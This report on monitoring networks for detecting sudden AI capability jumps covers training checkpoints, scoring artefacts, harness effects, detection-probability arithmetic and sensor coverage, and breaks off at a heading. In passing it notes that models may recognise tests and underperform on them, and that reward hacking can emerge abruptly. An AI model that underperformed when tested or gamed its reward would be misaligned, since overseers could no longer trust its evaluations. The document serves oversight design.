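# Monitoring networks for detecting sudden capability jumps in AI training

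## What a monitoring network would have to detect

A capability jump is a gain in what an AI system can do that is large compared with the earlier trend and happens in a short time relative to the interval between measurements. A monitoring network would combine tests, instruments and reporting channels so that people outside the training team learn of a jump soon after it happens. Safeguards take time to build, so a model that picks up a dangerous skill in a few days of training, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems, may have it well before its developer restricts access or a government warns the people who run those systems. In *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024) proposed an American reporting office because, they wrote, such skills can arise "unpredictably and undetected" during development and after release.

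### How developers train and test a model

A general-purpose AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run sets these parameters. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text and other data, and after each batch the training software adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the data a little better. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Chips linked closely enough to train one model together form a compute cluster. A run's size is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. For example, 100,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second perform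 about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

Progress in pre-training shows up in one number, the loss. Suppose that at position t in a text the model gave probability p_t to the token (a word or piece of a word) that in fact came next. Over N tokens the loss is

L = −(1/N) · Σ log p_t

Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss, so loss and log-perplexity are the same quantity. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026. Log-perplexity on its main evaluation data was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability assigned to the right token rose from 37% to 40%. That small change came with the ability to reason productively step by step, which nobody could have predicted from the change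 in loss.

Reinforcement learning comes after pre-training. The model attempts tasks, such as mathematics or programming problems, and the training software rewards the attempts that succeed. Pre-training loss does not depend on this stage, as Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* when he published his company's curve. The loss therefore misses much of a model's improvement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi found little difference on OpenAI's graph between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart, and concluded that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models.

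In both stages the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters at one moment. Checkpoints let engineers restart a run after a hardware failure, and each one is also a model that someone can test. A capability test sets the model tasks and scores the results. The score depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and fine-tuning (a short bout of further training) that testers use to bring out what the model can do. A benchmark may therefore reveal little about an early checkpoint that has not been fine-tuned. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum's April 2025 description of industry practice, gives testing times of days for mostly automated benchmarks, and a few days to a couple of weeks for closer study of a specific dangerous skill with manual tests and expert review.

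### Three events that look alike from outside

When a company announces a model that can do something its previous model could not, outsiders cannot tell from the announcement how the gain came about.

A capability may appear abruptly within one training run, so that one week's checkpoint fails a class of tasks and the next week's mostly succeeds. The loss curve can stay smooth even so. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, explains this with a hypothesis called the quantisation model of scaling. It holds that a model acquires discrete units of skill, each perhaps suddenly, but at different points in training because some occur more often in the data than others, so the total loss declines evenly. According to the same review, a test aimed at one skill and repeated at every checkpoint can detect a change that doesn't show in the total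 loss. Researchers dispute how many of the reported jumps are real and how many result from the way a test is scored.

A model can also improve gradually during a training run and still end up far ahead of the developer's previous model, because the new run used far more computation or a better method. Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model, may be such a case. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* placed it on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimated that Anthropic had made at least half a year's normal progress in two months. The essay also gives reasons to discount this estimate. Anthropic's internal benchmarks may favor its own model, and the pace may fall back if the company simply used more computation than its trend implied.

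How large such a step between models looks depends on the earlier trend, which can itself change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation nonprofit METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. A gain that is large compared with the first trend may be ordinary compared with the second, so anyone reporting a jump has to say which trend they are using.

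The third kind of event involves no new training run. Engineers give an existing model better prompts, more time to reason, or better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it plan and use tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes several scientific results from AI systems more to this kind of integration than to the raw power of the newest models. A model that passed its tests in March can therefore be more dangerous in June, even though its parameters have not changed. Detecting the change would require repeating the tests with the new tools.

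Of these, an abrupt change during a training run leaves the least time to react and demands the most from a network. A jump from one model to the next at least coincides with an event the developer has planned.

### Rare, sudden and local

Capability jumps are rare, which makes alarms hard to calibrate. Designers need data from many past jumps, and from many runs without one, to know how often an alarm is right. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), a study of small models, produced runs without jumps by training comparison models that could not learn a skill, either because the training signal it needs had been removed or because the architecture blocked it. Frontier developers have a single run of each kind and no blocked counterparts. With so few examples, even a monitor that had caught three jumps out of three could have a true detection rate as low as 37% at the usual 95% confidence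 level.

Past cases are also weak evidence of which skill will appear next. Pachocki expects new capabilities to appear as OpenAI's models reach a log-perplexity between 0.68 and 0.70. According to the Free Press Journal, he does not know which ones and concedes that the company may not be testing for them.

Scheduled tests can miss a sudden jump in capability. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), provides for "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold set below the level of real concern, so that a model triggers the alert before it can reach that level between tests. The margin must be at least as large as the most the model might gain between tests, and the possibility of a jump makes that gain unpredictable. Tracking published benchmark scores is even slower. In experiments on synthetic data, the method in *A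 Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) needed about three months of results to detect that the pace of frontier progress had doubled.

The event is also local, happening to one model at one company on one cluster or a few. Public trends obscure this. In a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on the forum LessWrong, nostalgebraist (2024) broke down the industry's acceleration by company. The widely noticed break in the frontier trend in mid-to-late 2024 came from OpenAI's models, while Anthropic's showed no speed-up until late 2025. nostalgebraist concedes that the data are sparse. Still, a person with perfect records from Anthropic in 2024 would have learned nothing from them about the change at OpenAI. Seismometers can detect a distant earthquake because the ground carries the shock, but nothing comparable carries a capability gain from one company's cluster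 to another's, so each place where a jump might occur needs its own observer.

### The model, the cluster and the report

An observer with access to the model under training can test checkpoints, track the loss and compute other signals from the model's losses or activations. Only an observer with this access can measure capability itself. The results depend on which tests the observer chooses, because no one can put a model in every possible situation, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in it. The observer needs the developer's consent or a legal power to compel access.

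At the cluster, an instrument can observe power, chips or network traffic without touching the model. In each iteration of large-scale training, the chips compute at high power and then exchange results at lower power, so the facility's electricity demand rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector for this pattern that needs only a meter outside the operator's control. On simulated data from operators who did not try to hide, it found at least 96% of training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) uses the remote measurements that grid operators already collect, and describes how a job spread over several campuses produces the same pattern at each of them.

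A power sensor can show that a large training run is under way and how long it has lasted, which is useful when nobody has declared the run. It measures the periodic pattern of power use during training, not what the model has learned, so the trace would look much the same the day before a capability jump and the day after. A gain from better scaffolding need not produce this pattern, because it can happen without training.

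Reports that leave the company, whether from management, employees or outside assessors, can cover every kind of jump, but they contain only what somebody noticed, understood and passed on. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that in training, a flag helps only if it reaches a suitable reviewer, and that human reviewers examine only part of what automated monitors flag.

### One jump, followed to a government's desk

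In a hypothetical reinforcement learning run, a developer tests a checkpoint every week. On day 0, the day after one of these tests, the model's success rate at finding and exploiting flaws in unfamiliar software rises from 5% to 60% within hours. The power meter at the site records the same pattern as before.

The next checkpoint goes to the automated tests on day 6, and by day 9 the results show a cyber score far above the line through earlier checkpoints. If the test suite had contained no cyber tasks, the jump would have gone unnoticed until an engineer happened to see the skill in use. The evaluation team first suspects a fault, perhaps a changed prompt or leaked answers, and reruns the old and new checkpoints under identical conditions. By day 11 the reruns have shown the same difference. A closer assessment with manual tests and outside experts takes two weeks, the slow end of the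 range that the Frontier Model Forum gives.

Meanwhile, the training run continues, and colleagues want to use the new checkpoint in their own work. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before wider internal use of the model as an agent, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. A similar review could stop the checkpoint from spreading through the company. But Anthropic's review focused on alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends, so a well-behaved model with a startling new skill might pass.

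On day 25 an authorized executive approves a report to the government. In Kraprayoon and colleagues' scheme, the evaluation team is the "finder". A government office is the "coordinator", which receives the report, judges its urgency and forwards it to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to act on it. If this takes three days, the people who protect hospital or power-grid software learn of the skill on day 28.

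The two-week assessment comes from industry practice. The other intervals are invented, but the proportions are still instructive. Waiting for the next test took six of the 28 days, and confirming and interpreting the result took nineteen. In this example, testing twice as often would bring the warning forward by only about three days.

### What exists in late 2026

Most testing of AI models still takes place inside the companies that develop them, as Kumari reported in November in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Some developers use quick, repeated benchmarks during training as leading indicators. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a few developers had begun to build live dashboards for spotting capability jumps in April 2025, but these were not established practice. OpenAI tracks flags for misaligned behaviour from step to step through reinforcement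 learning, so it already has the means for continuous tracking, though it uses them to detect misalignment rather than capability jumps.

Apollo Research complained in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that, until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before public release. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff can receive checkpoints, training data and source code as each assessment requires. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models while they train, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. None of the four assignments, as ITPro describes them, is to watch for sudden gains in capability. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group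 Nightingale, told reporters that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the groups seemed free to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Some developers have legal duties to report serious incidents to governments. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) went further, proposing that developers rapidly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk from new capabilities that AI-accelerated research produces. The power sensors are prototypes, and Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real multi-chip facility.

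Nobody has publicly described a working network that joins company tests, cluster sensors and government reports to catch capability jumps. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists the lack of real-time indicators of rapid capability gains among the field's gaps. Many of the most informative measurements, such as how many experiments AI agents run and how much of the code they write, are proprietary, so developers are best placed to build the first part of any such network.

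## How abrupt capability gains arise and when they are only apparent

The loss is an average over all tokens, so learning a rarely needed skill hardly changes it. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and learning it cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to 0.5. The overall loss falls by 0.00045, far too little to notice on a chart.

Researchers have mostly used small models to study whether skills really arrive abruptly, because small models are cheap enough to train many times with many saved checkpoints.

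### Skills that arrive all at once

The best-understood case concerns in-context learning, a model's use of the earlier part of a text to predict what comes next. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers through training. Transformers, the design behind most current language models, are stacks of layers containing attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The researchers measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this gap grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed constant. For the large models, this growth happened 1–2% of the way through training.

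Two heads in different layers produce the effect together. A previous-token head records at each position which token came before it. An induction head then uses these records to find an earlier occurrence of the current token, and raises the probability of whatever followed it there. Once "Marie Curie" has appeared in a text, the next "Marie" makes "Curie" likely. Single-layer models cannot chain two heads this way, and they never showed the change. When the researchers altered the architecture so that one head could do both jobs, single-layer models acquired the ability too, and deeper models acquired it earlier. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. The evidence for large models is weaker because it is mostly correlational and rests on about 15 checkpoints per run.

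This transition was visible as a small bump in the loss curve because repeated phrases are common in text. Most skills apply to less of the text, and Olsson and colleagues noted that learning arithmetic would make only a microscopic bump in the same curve.

Grokking is an abrupt gain of another kind, in which a network memorises its training examples long before it can handle new ones. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters on half the entries in a table of division modulo 97 and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the training half was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the withheld half showed little improvement until 100,000 steps and approached perfection only near a million. Because training accuracy was already nearly perfect, monitoring it alone would not have revealed the later gain.

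The delay depends on data being scarce. In a related task, when the network trained on only 25–30% of the table, removing one more percentage point lengthened the median delay by 40–50%. With plentiful data, the two accuracy curves moved together. *Omnigrok* (2022) also found grokking on images, film reviews and molecular data, but in a weaker form and in a somewhat artificial set-up. These limits make grokking a poor basis for predicting what will happen in a frontier run, though it is still a good reason to test models on unseen problems.

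### Why the total can stay smooth

The quantisation model of scaling has a precise form. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, supposed that prediction divides into skills, or quanta, that a network has either learned or not. They ranked the quanta by how often the data call for them, and assumed that the k-th is needed with probability

p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

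where α is a positive constant. If each quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the examples that need it, and the network learns the commonest ones first, then the loss after n quanta is approximately

L_n ≈ L_∞ + C · n^−α

where L_∞ is the loss that remains when every quantum has been learned and C is a constant. This is the smooth power law that developers see in practice, although every term in the sum arrived as a step.

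To test the idea, the researchers built a task out of 500 subtasks. Each example named a subtask and gave 100 bits, and the network had to predict whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. They set α to 0.4, so the most common subtask made up about a third of the examples and the hundredth most common about one in 1,800. Solving the hundredth therefore removed only about 0.05% of the initial loss. The loss on each subtask stayed on a plateau and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the average loss followed a power law.

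In this model, if the number of steps needed to learn a quantum is proportional to 1/p_k, the two-hundredth quantum takes about 2.6 times as long to learn as the hundredth. Skills that are rare in the training data would appear late in the run, each with almost no effect on the loss.

The pattern is less clear in real language. Michaud and colleagues also compared models of different sizes in Pythia, a public family of language models from the research group EleutherAI, on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens the loss dropped at one particular size, but for most it fell at several. They suggested that predicting such tokens draws on several quanta at once. Gradual learning would produce similar results, and *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) proposed a rival model in which networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel. Under the quantisation model, a test of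 one skill would show a sudden improvement, while under the rival model it would show a gradual one, which would give monitors more warning.

Recent work on the Pythia models suggests that language models gain skills abruptly, at least for simple skills. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on tasks such as repeating a string, continuing a numbered list and working out which of two people in a sentence received something. The probability that the model gave to the correct next token stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Those checkpoints were 1,000 training steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the jump took no more than 0.7% of training.

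They then imposed the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint after the jump on the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the missing performance. The earlier checkpoint evidently already had much of what the skill required but lacked the last few connections.

In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) reached a similar conclusion by disabling one part of a working circuit (a group of components that together perform a task). A median of 17% of the capability survived, compared with the 50–83% expected if the remaining parts earned partial credit. If a nearly complete circuit retains so little of the capability, adding the last part produces most of the gain. This is a single-author preprint, so it needs independent confirmation.

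A model can also get worse at a task while its overall loss falls. In *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a Pythia model with 160 million parameters fell below chance at identifying who received something, and later recovered. Over the same period, its loss on ordinary text fell steadily, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000.

### Jumps that the scoring creates

Much of the public argument about sudden capabilities concerns finished models of different sizes, not checkpoints from a single run. In 2022 Wei and colleagues drew attention to what they called emergent abilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they defined these as abilities on which models perform at random up to a certain scale and well above random beyond it.

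Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the scoring. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their case. The underlying quantity, such as the probability of reasoning correctly, may rise smoothly, but an all-or-nothing score like exact-match accuracy makes the rise look sudden. When Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the same models with continuous measures, they found mostly smooth curves.

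The effect is easy to reproduce. Take a task of n steps that counts as solved only if every step succeeds, and let p be the chance of success at each step. If the steps are independent and the model cannot recover from an error, the chance of solving the whole task is p^n. For 20 steps:

| Success per step | Success on the whole task | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.2% | 87 |
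| 0.85 | 3.9% | 26 |
| 0.90 | 12.2% | 8 |
| 0.95 | 35.8% | 3 |
| 0.99 | 81.8% | 1.2 |

A steady rise in the success rate per step from 0.80 to 0.95 multiplies the rate of full success on a 20-step task by about 31. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) points out that a curve like x^n, where x is the success rate per step and n is the number of steps, seems to jump when one samples it at only a few points. Small tests can also make a gain look sudden by missing early ability. A model with a true success rate of 1.2% will fail every one of 50 attempts more than half the time, and its testers may record that it has no ability.

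The danger can rise suddenly whether or not anything sudden happened inside the model. Suppose the 20 steps are those of a break-in to a hospital's network. At a success rate of 0.80 per step, an attacker needs 87 attempts on average, and each one gives the defenders a chance to notice. At 0.95, the average falls to about three.

Testers can anticipate a jump that has a smooth cause, though, if they score each step separately. They would see the score rise from 0.80 to 0.85 to 0.90 and could estimate roughly when full success would become common. Testers who record only complete successes would get most of their warning after the danger had arrived. The step-by-step score is better for warning and the full-task score is better for judging harm, so a test suite needs both.

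### Jumps that survive a change of score

Several groups have tried continuous measures and still found jumps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) is especially relevant because it tested intermediate checkpoints, using two multiple-choice exams, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese. Besides accuracy, it measured the probability the model gave to the correct choice and the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the right answers. On all three measures, performance began to improve only once the pre-training loss fell below a certain level.

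*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects to the threshold that Schaeffer and his co-authors used to decide which abilities count as emergent. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models of increasing size would not meet it, though most people would call the last step a jump. Even by their own count, 8% of the tasks with the sharpest apparent breakthroughs in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, remained emergent.

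A jump in a continuous measure such as probability can also be only apparent, because probability is a non-linear scale. A model computes an unbounded score for each possible token, then converts the scores to probabilities. If the correct token has only one serious competitor, and its score rises steadily from 5 below the competitor's to 5 above, its probability rises from 0.7% to 99.3%, with most of the change in the middle. This could account for some of the sharpness of the jumps that Baherwani and colleagues found in correct-token probability. Their experiment with transplanted attention patterns is better evidence of a real internal change than the shape of the curve.

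Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, disagreed with both camps. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds at each model size. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting parameters. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that failed, with few in between. The split remained when the researchers replaced exact-match accuracy with a measure based on the worst loss on any single token.

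A jump can also be misleading because of chance differences between training runs. In a simpler counting task, with the same data and settings, one random seed produced a sharp breakthrough as the models grew and another produced a nearly straight line. The probability that a run would succeed changed smoothly with size. When a developer trains one model at each size, a lucky run after an unlucky one looks like a threshold that the larger model has crossed. The larger model does have the skill, but the size at which it appeared is partly chance.

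The researchers found the same pattern in a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They reset its final layer 80 times and continued training each version on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions, nearly all 80 versions scored close to zero. With 10%, they split into one group near zero and another at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all of them scored about 25% or higher. The lower group had failed to answer in the required multiple-choice format. Part of a benchmark jump may therefore come from a model learning the answer format rather than the subject.

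### How much the timing varies

The Pythia results suggest that training a small copy of a model first would give a developer, at best, a rough probability of when a dangerous skill will appear. Baherwani and colleagues studied ten runs at each size that differed only in their seeds, and the same skill appeared at widely different points in training. Some of the smaller models never learned to repeat a string, but all ten runs did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

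Even within one training run, a model may not acquire a skill at a single step. Different examples of the same task became solvable at different steps, and only seven of the ten largest models could solve every example of the copying task that the researchers tried. A test that averages over many examples would show a slower rise than any single example.

Changes to the training recipe can also change when skills appear. When the same group first trained models briefly on artificial data, some skills tended to appear earlier, though with only four seeds they drew no firm conclusion. The timing seen in an earlier run may not hold for a run with new data.

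### Reinforcement learning

There is far less evidence about reinforcement learning, the stage that has probably produced most of OpenAI's recent gains. Olsson and colleagues mention in passing that reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its designers wanted, can emerge abruptly. Their own experiments were on pre-training, as were the Pythia studies.

Abrupt gains are plausible at this stage if training rewards only complete solutions. Suppose the model gets 16 attempts at each problem in the 20-step task. If it completes each step with probability 0.80, all 16 attempts fail on 83% of problems, and the model learns nothing from them. At 0.95, all 16 fail on fewer than one in 1,000 problems. Progress would be slow while successes were rare and would speed up as they became common, so the scoring rule would contribute to a real acceleration as well as an apparent one.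 Developers can soften the effect by rewarding partial progress or starting with easier problems. It is not publicly known how often such accelerations occur in frontier runs or how steep they are.

### A gain with no training at all

Better scaffolding can produce very large gains without any training. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by the games' maker, ARC Prize, reports two sets of results for the model. Each set used a different harness, the software that connects the model to the game. The Standard harness passes on only the notes that the model chooses to write for itself. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

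| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, came out on the same day. They differ in reasoning effort as well as harness, so it is fairer to compare scores at high effort, where the harness accounts for 45 points. At low effort, it accounts for 80 points.

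OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect in July. Retaining reasoning and condensing conversations tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. People still compared results from different harnesses. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread after Astra's launch set its 99.9% on the Provider Adapter against Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness, a gain of 92 points. TNW says it printed this comparison too. With both models on the Standard harness, the gain is 55 points. That is still very large, and ARC Prize called Astra a "noticeable step-function change" in what frontier models can do.

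A monitor that changed harness between two checkpoints would thus report a jump where training had produced none. Keeping to the Standard harness for consistency may be a more dangerous mistake, because the monitor would have underestimated what Astra could do for anyone who connected it properly. Monitors can avoid both mistakes by running every checkpoint on a fixed harness for comparison and on the best available one to estimate danger.

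### What a monitor has to resolve

The size of a jump depends on the scale used to measure it. The rise in the per-step success rate from 0.80 to 0.95 is a gain of 15 points on one test and 35 on another, and the ratio of new to old scores differs far more between the two tests. An alarm threshold of, say, 20 points has no meaning until someone has fixed the score, the harness and the number of attempts.

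Whether a capability gain looks abrupt or gradual depends on how long it takes relative to the time between tests. The sharpest Pythia transitions took at most 0.7% of the training run. In a 90-day run, the same fraction would be about 15 hours, so weekly tests would usually measure the model only before and after the change. Nobody has established that this fraction holds for larger models. A jump that comes from gradual progress at each step of a long task may take weeks, and frequent tests would show it building up.

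Jumps can also be narrow. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions spread evenly over 20 skills, and a model goes from failing every question on one skill to answering all of them correctly. The total score rises by only five percentage points, which could look like ordinary progress. A monitor needs separate scores for each dangerous skill, and enough questions on each to tell a real change from luck.

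Researchers have measured very little of this at frontier scale. Baherwani and colleagues tested models only up to 410 million parameters and call it an open question whether their results extend to larger models and more sophisticated skills. Michaud and colleagues went up to 6.4 billion, but their evidence for abrupt change in language models comes from comparing models of different sizes. The Astra scores come from a finished frontier system, so they don't show how quickly its abilities arrived during training.

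## What the probability of detection depends on

A network's detection probability is the chance that every step from testing to warning succeeds within a stated time. In the hypothetical run described earlier, the warning reached the defenders on day 28 because the developer tested the model, the test suite included cyber tasks, and an executive approved the report. If any of these steps had failed, the defenders would have heard nothing. The network detected that jump within 30 days but not within two weeks, so a detection probability means very little without a deadline.

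### A chain of conditional probabilities

Four things have to happen. The network must cover the run in which the jump occurs (C), which means having an observer with access to that run. A test must take place soon enough after the jump (T). The test must register the gain (S), and somebody must report the result to the people outside who need it (R). The probability of all four is

P(detection) = P(C) · P(T | C) · P(S | C, T) · P(R | C, T, S)

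where the vertical bar means "given that". The formula doesn't assume that the steps are independent. It does require each probability to refer only to jumps that got through the earlier steps.

Nobody has measured any of these four numbers for a frontier developer, so the values here are invented. Multiplying 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9 gives about 0.30, so this network would miss about seven jumps in ten, even though each step looks tolerable alone.

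| Step | Probability (invented) | Jumps lost at this step, out of 1,000 | Detection probability if this step never failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run is covered | 0.8 | 200 | 0.38 |
| A test falls in time | 0.7 | 240 | 0.43 |
| The test registers the gain | 0.6 | 224 | 0.50 |
| Somebody reports the result | 0.9 | 34 | 0.34 |

The detection probability is a product of several factors, so adding a percentage point to the smallest factor raises it the most. Raising test sensitivity from 0.6 to 0.9 lifts the detection probability to 0.45, while raising coverage from 0.8 to 0.95 lifts it only to 0.36. Even if sensitivity rose by the same 15 points as coverage, the detection probability would be higher, at 0.38.

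The largest loss in the table is at the timing step, but fixing timing helps less than fixing sensitivity. Testing earlier gives more jumps a chance to be detected, but the test still misses 40% of gains, whereas the additional jumps that a better test detects only need to be reported. A developer may still reasonably start by testing more often if that is cheap and better elicitation needs months of research.

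High targets are demanding. Four equal steps would each need a probability of about 0.97 to give a detection probability of 0.9.

The word "given" in the formula also matters in practice, because quick tests tend to be shallow. Suppose half of the covered runs get frequent automated benchmarks, with a 0.95 chance of a test in time but only a 0.35 chance that the test registers the gain. The other half get slow expert assessments, with chances of 0.45 and 0.85. The averages are still 0.7 and 0.6, so using them in the formula would again give 0.30. The true figure is 0.26, because most of the tests that happen in time are automated benchmarks, which are less likely to register the gain.

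Errors in the estimates also compound. If each of the four original numbers could be off by 0.1 in either direction, the detection probability could be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.50. A planner with such rough estimates can still identify the weakest step, but should not quote a single figure for the whole network.

### Adding observers, and what they share

An obvious remedy for an unreliable sensor is to add more of them. If each of n sensors registers a jump with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all of them miss it is

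(1 − p)^n

A sensor can be a test suite, an outside evaluator or an employee in a position to notice a jump. Four sensors that each detect half of all jumps would together miss about 6% of them, if each sensor's misses were independent of the others'.

Independence is a strong assumption. Let c be the probability of a common-cause failure, a single fault that blinds every sensor at once. The chance of a miss becomes

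c + (1 − c)(1 − p)^n

With p = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the four sensors miss 16% of jumps.

| Number of sensors | Misses if independent | Misses with a 10% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 55% |
| 2 | 25% | 33% |
| 4 | 6% | 16% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 10.4% |
| 16 | 0.002% | 10.0% |

Adding sensors cannot lower the miss rate below c. Doubling the number of sensors from four to eight lowers it to 10.4%. Keeping four sensors and halving c lowers it to 10.9%, which is nearly as good and may cost much less.

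AI testing has several common causes of failure. If four evaluators connect a model to their tasks through the same poor harness, all four will underestimate it, and the ARC-AGI-3 results show that a harness can add 80 points to a score. A model that recognises tests may underperform on all of them. The four outside groups that signed agreements with OpenAI use different methods, but they all depend on the company for checkpoints, so none of them can test a checkpoint that never leaves the training team.

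In the product formula, the steps before and after the test are common causes of failure for all evaluators. Suppose the developer in the invented example hires a second, independent evaluator who also registers 60% of gains. Together the two would register 84%, and the detection probability would rise from 0.30 to 0.42. Adding more evaluators could never raise it above 0.50, because no evaluator can help when the run is not covered, the tests come too late or nobody passes on the result.

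Redundancy works best when the observers fail for different reasons. An evaluator who tests finished answers, a researcher who studies the model's activations and an engineer who uses the model every day could all miss the same jump, but probably for different reasons.

### How far a signal carries

How many sensors a network needs depends above all on the distance at which each can register the event. Suppose designers scatter sensors at random over a large area, with an average of λ per square kilometre, and each can register the event up to r kilometres away. The average number of sensors in range of any point is then λπr². For random placement, the chance that there is at least one in range is

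1 − exp(−λπr²)

A 95% chance of detection requires an average of three sensors in range. Because the formula squares the reach, r, doubling it cuts the number of sensors needed by three-quarters. For an area the size of the Earth's surface, treated as flat, the formula gives these numbers.

| Reach of each sensor | Sensors needed for a 95% chance of at least one in range |
|---|---|
| 100 km | 49,000 |
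| 1,000 km | 490 |
| 5,000 km | 20 |

Covering every point is harder than covering most points, because random placement leaves some gaps. *On Whitespace Identification Using Randomly Deployed Sensors* (Vaze and Murthy, 2012) shows that for n sensors listening for radio transmitters in a fixed area, the reach each sensor needs to leave no gaps shrinks in proportion to √(log n / n). Going from 1,000 sensors to 10,000 would therefore cut the required reach by a factor of 2.7, compared with 3.2 if the sensors could divide the area without gaps. The same scaling holds when each sensor gives a wrong reading with some probability below one-half, since a majority vote among neighbours corrects the errors. That result assumes the errors are independent, which they would not be if they had a common cause.

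Reach is not a fixed property of the sensor. In a standard model that Fanaei, Valenti and Schmid (2014), in *Effects of Spatial Randomness on Locating a Point Source with Distributed Sensors*, used for radio and sound, the power received at distance d is

P = P_0 · (d_0 / d)^α

where P_0 is the power at a reference distance d_0, and α sets how quickly the signal fades. If α is 2, a sensor twice as far away receives a quarter of the power. A strong source remains above the background noise at a greater distance than a weak one, so the same network may be dense enough for large events and too sparse for small ones.

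Detection also depends on where the sensors happen to fall relative to the source. One simulated layout had 50 sensors in a circle of radius 50. Only one sensor was within 14 units of the source, while an even spread would have put about four there. A designer who knew only the average density would have expected much better reception than that source got.

### A network built for rare explosions

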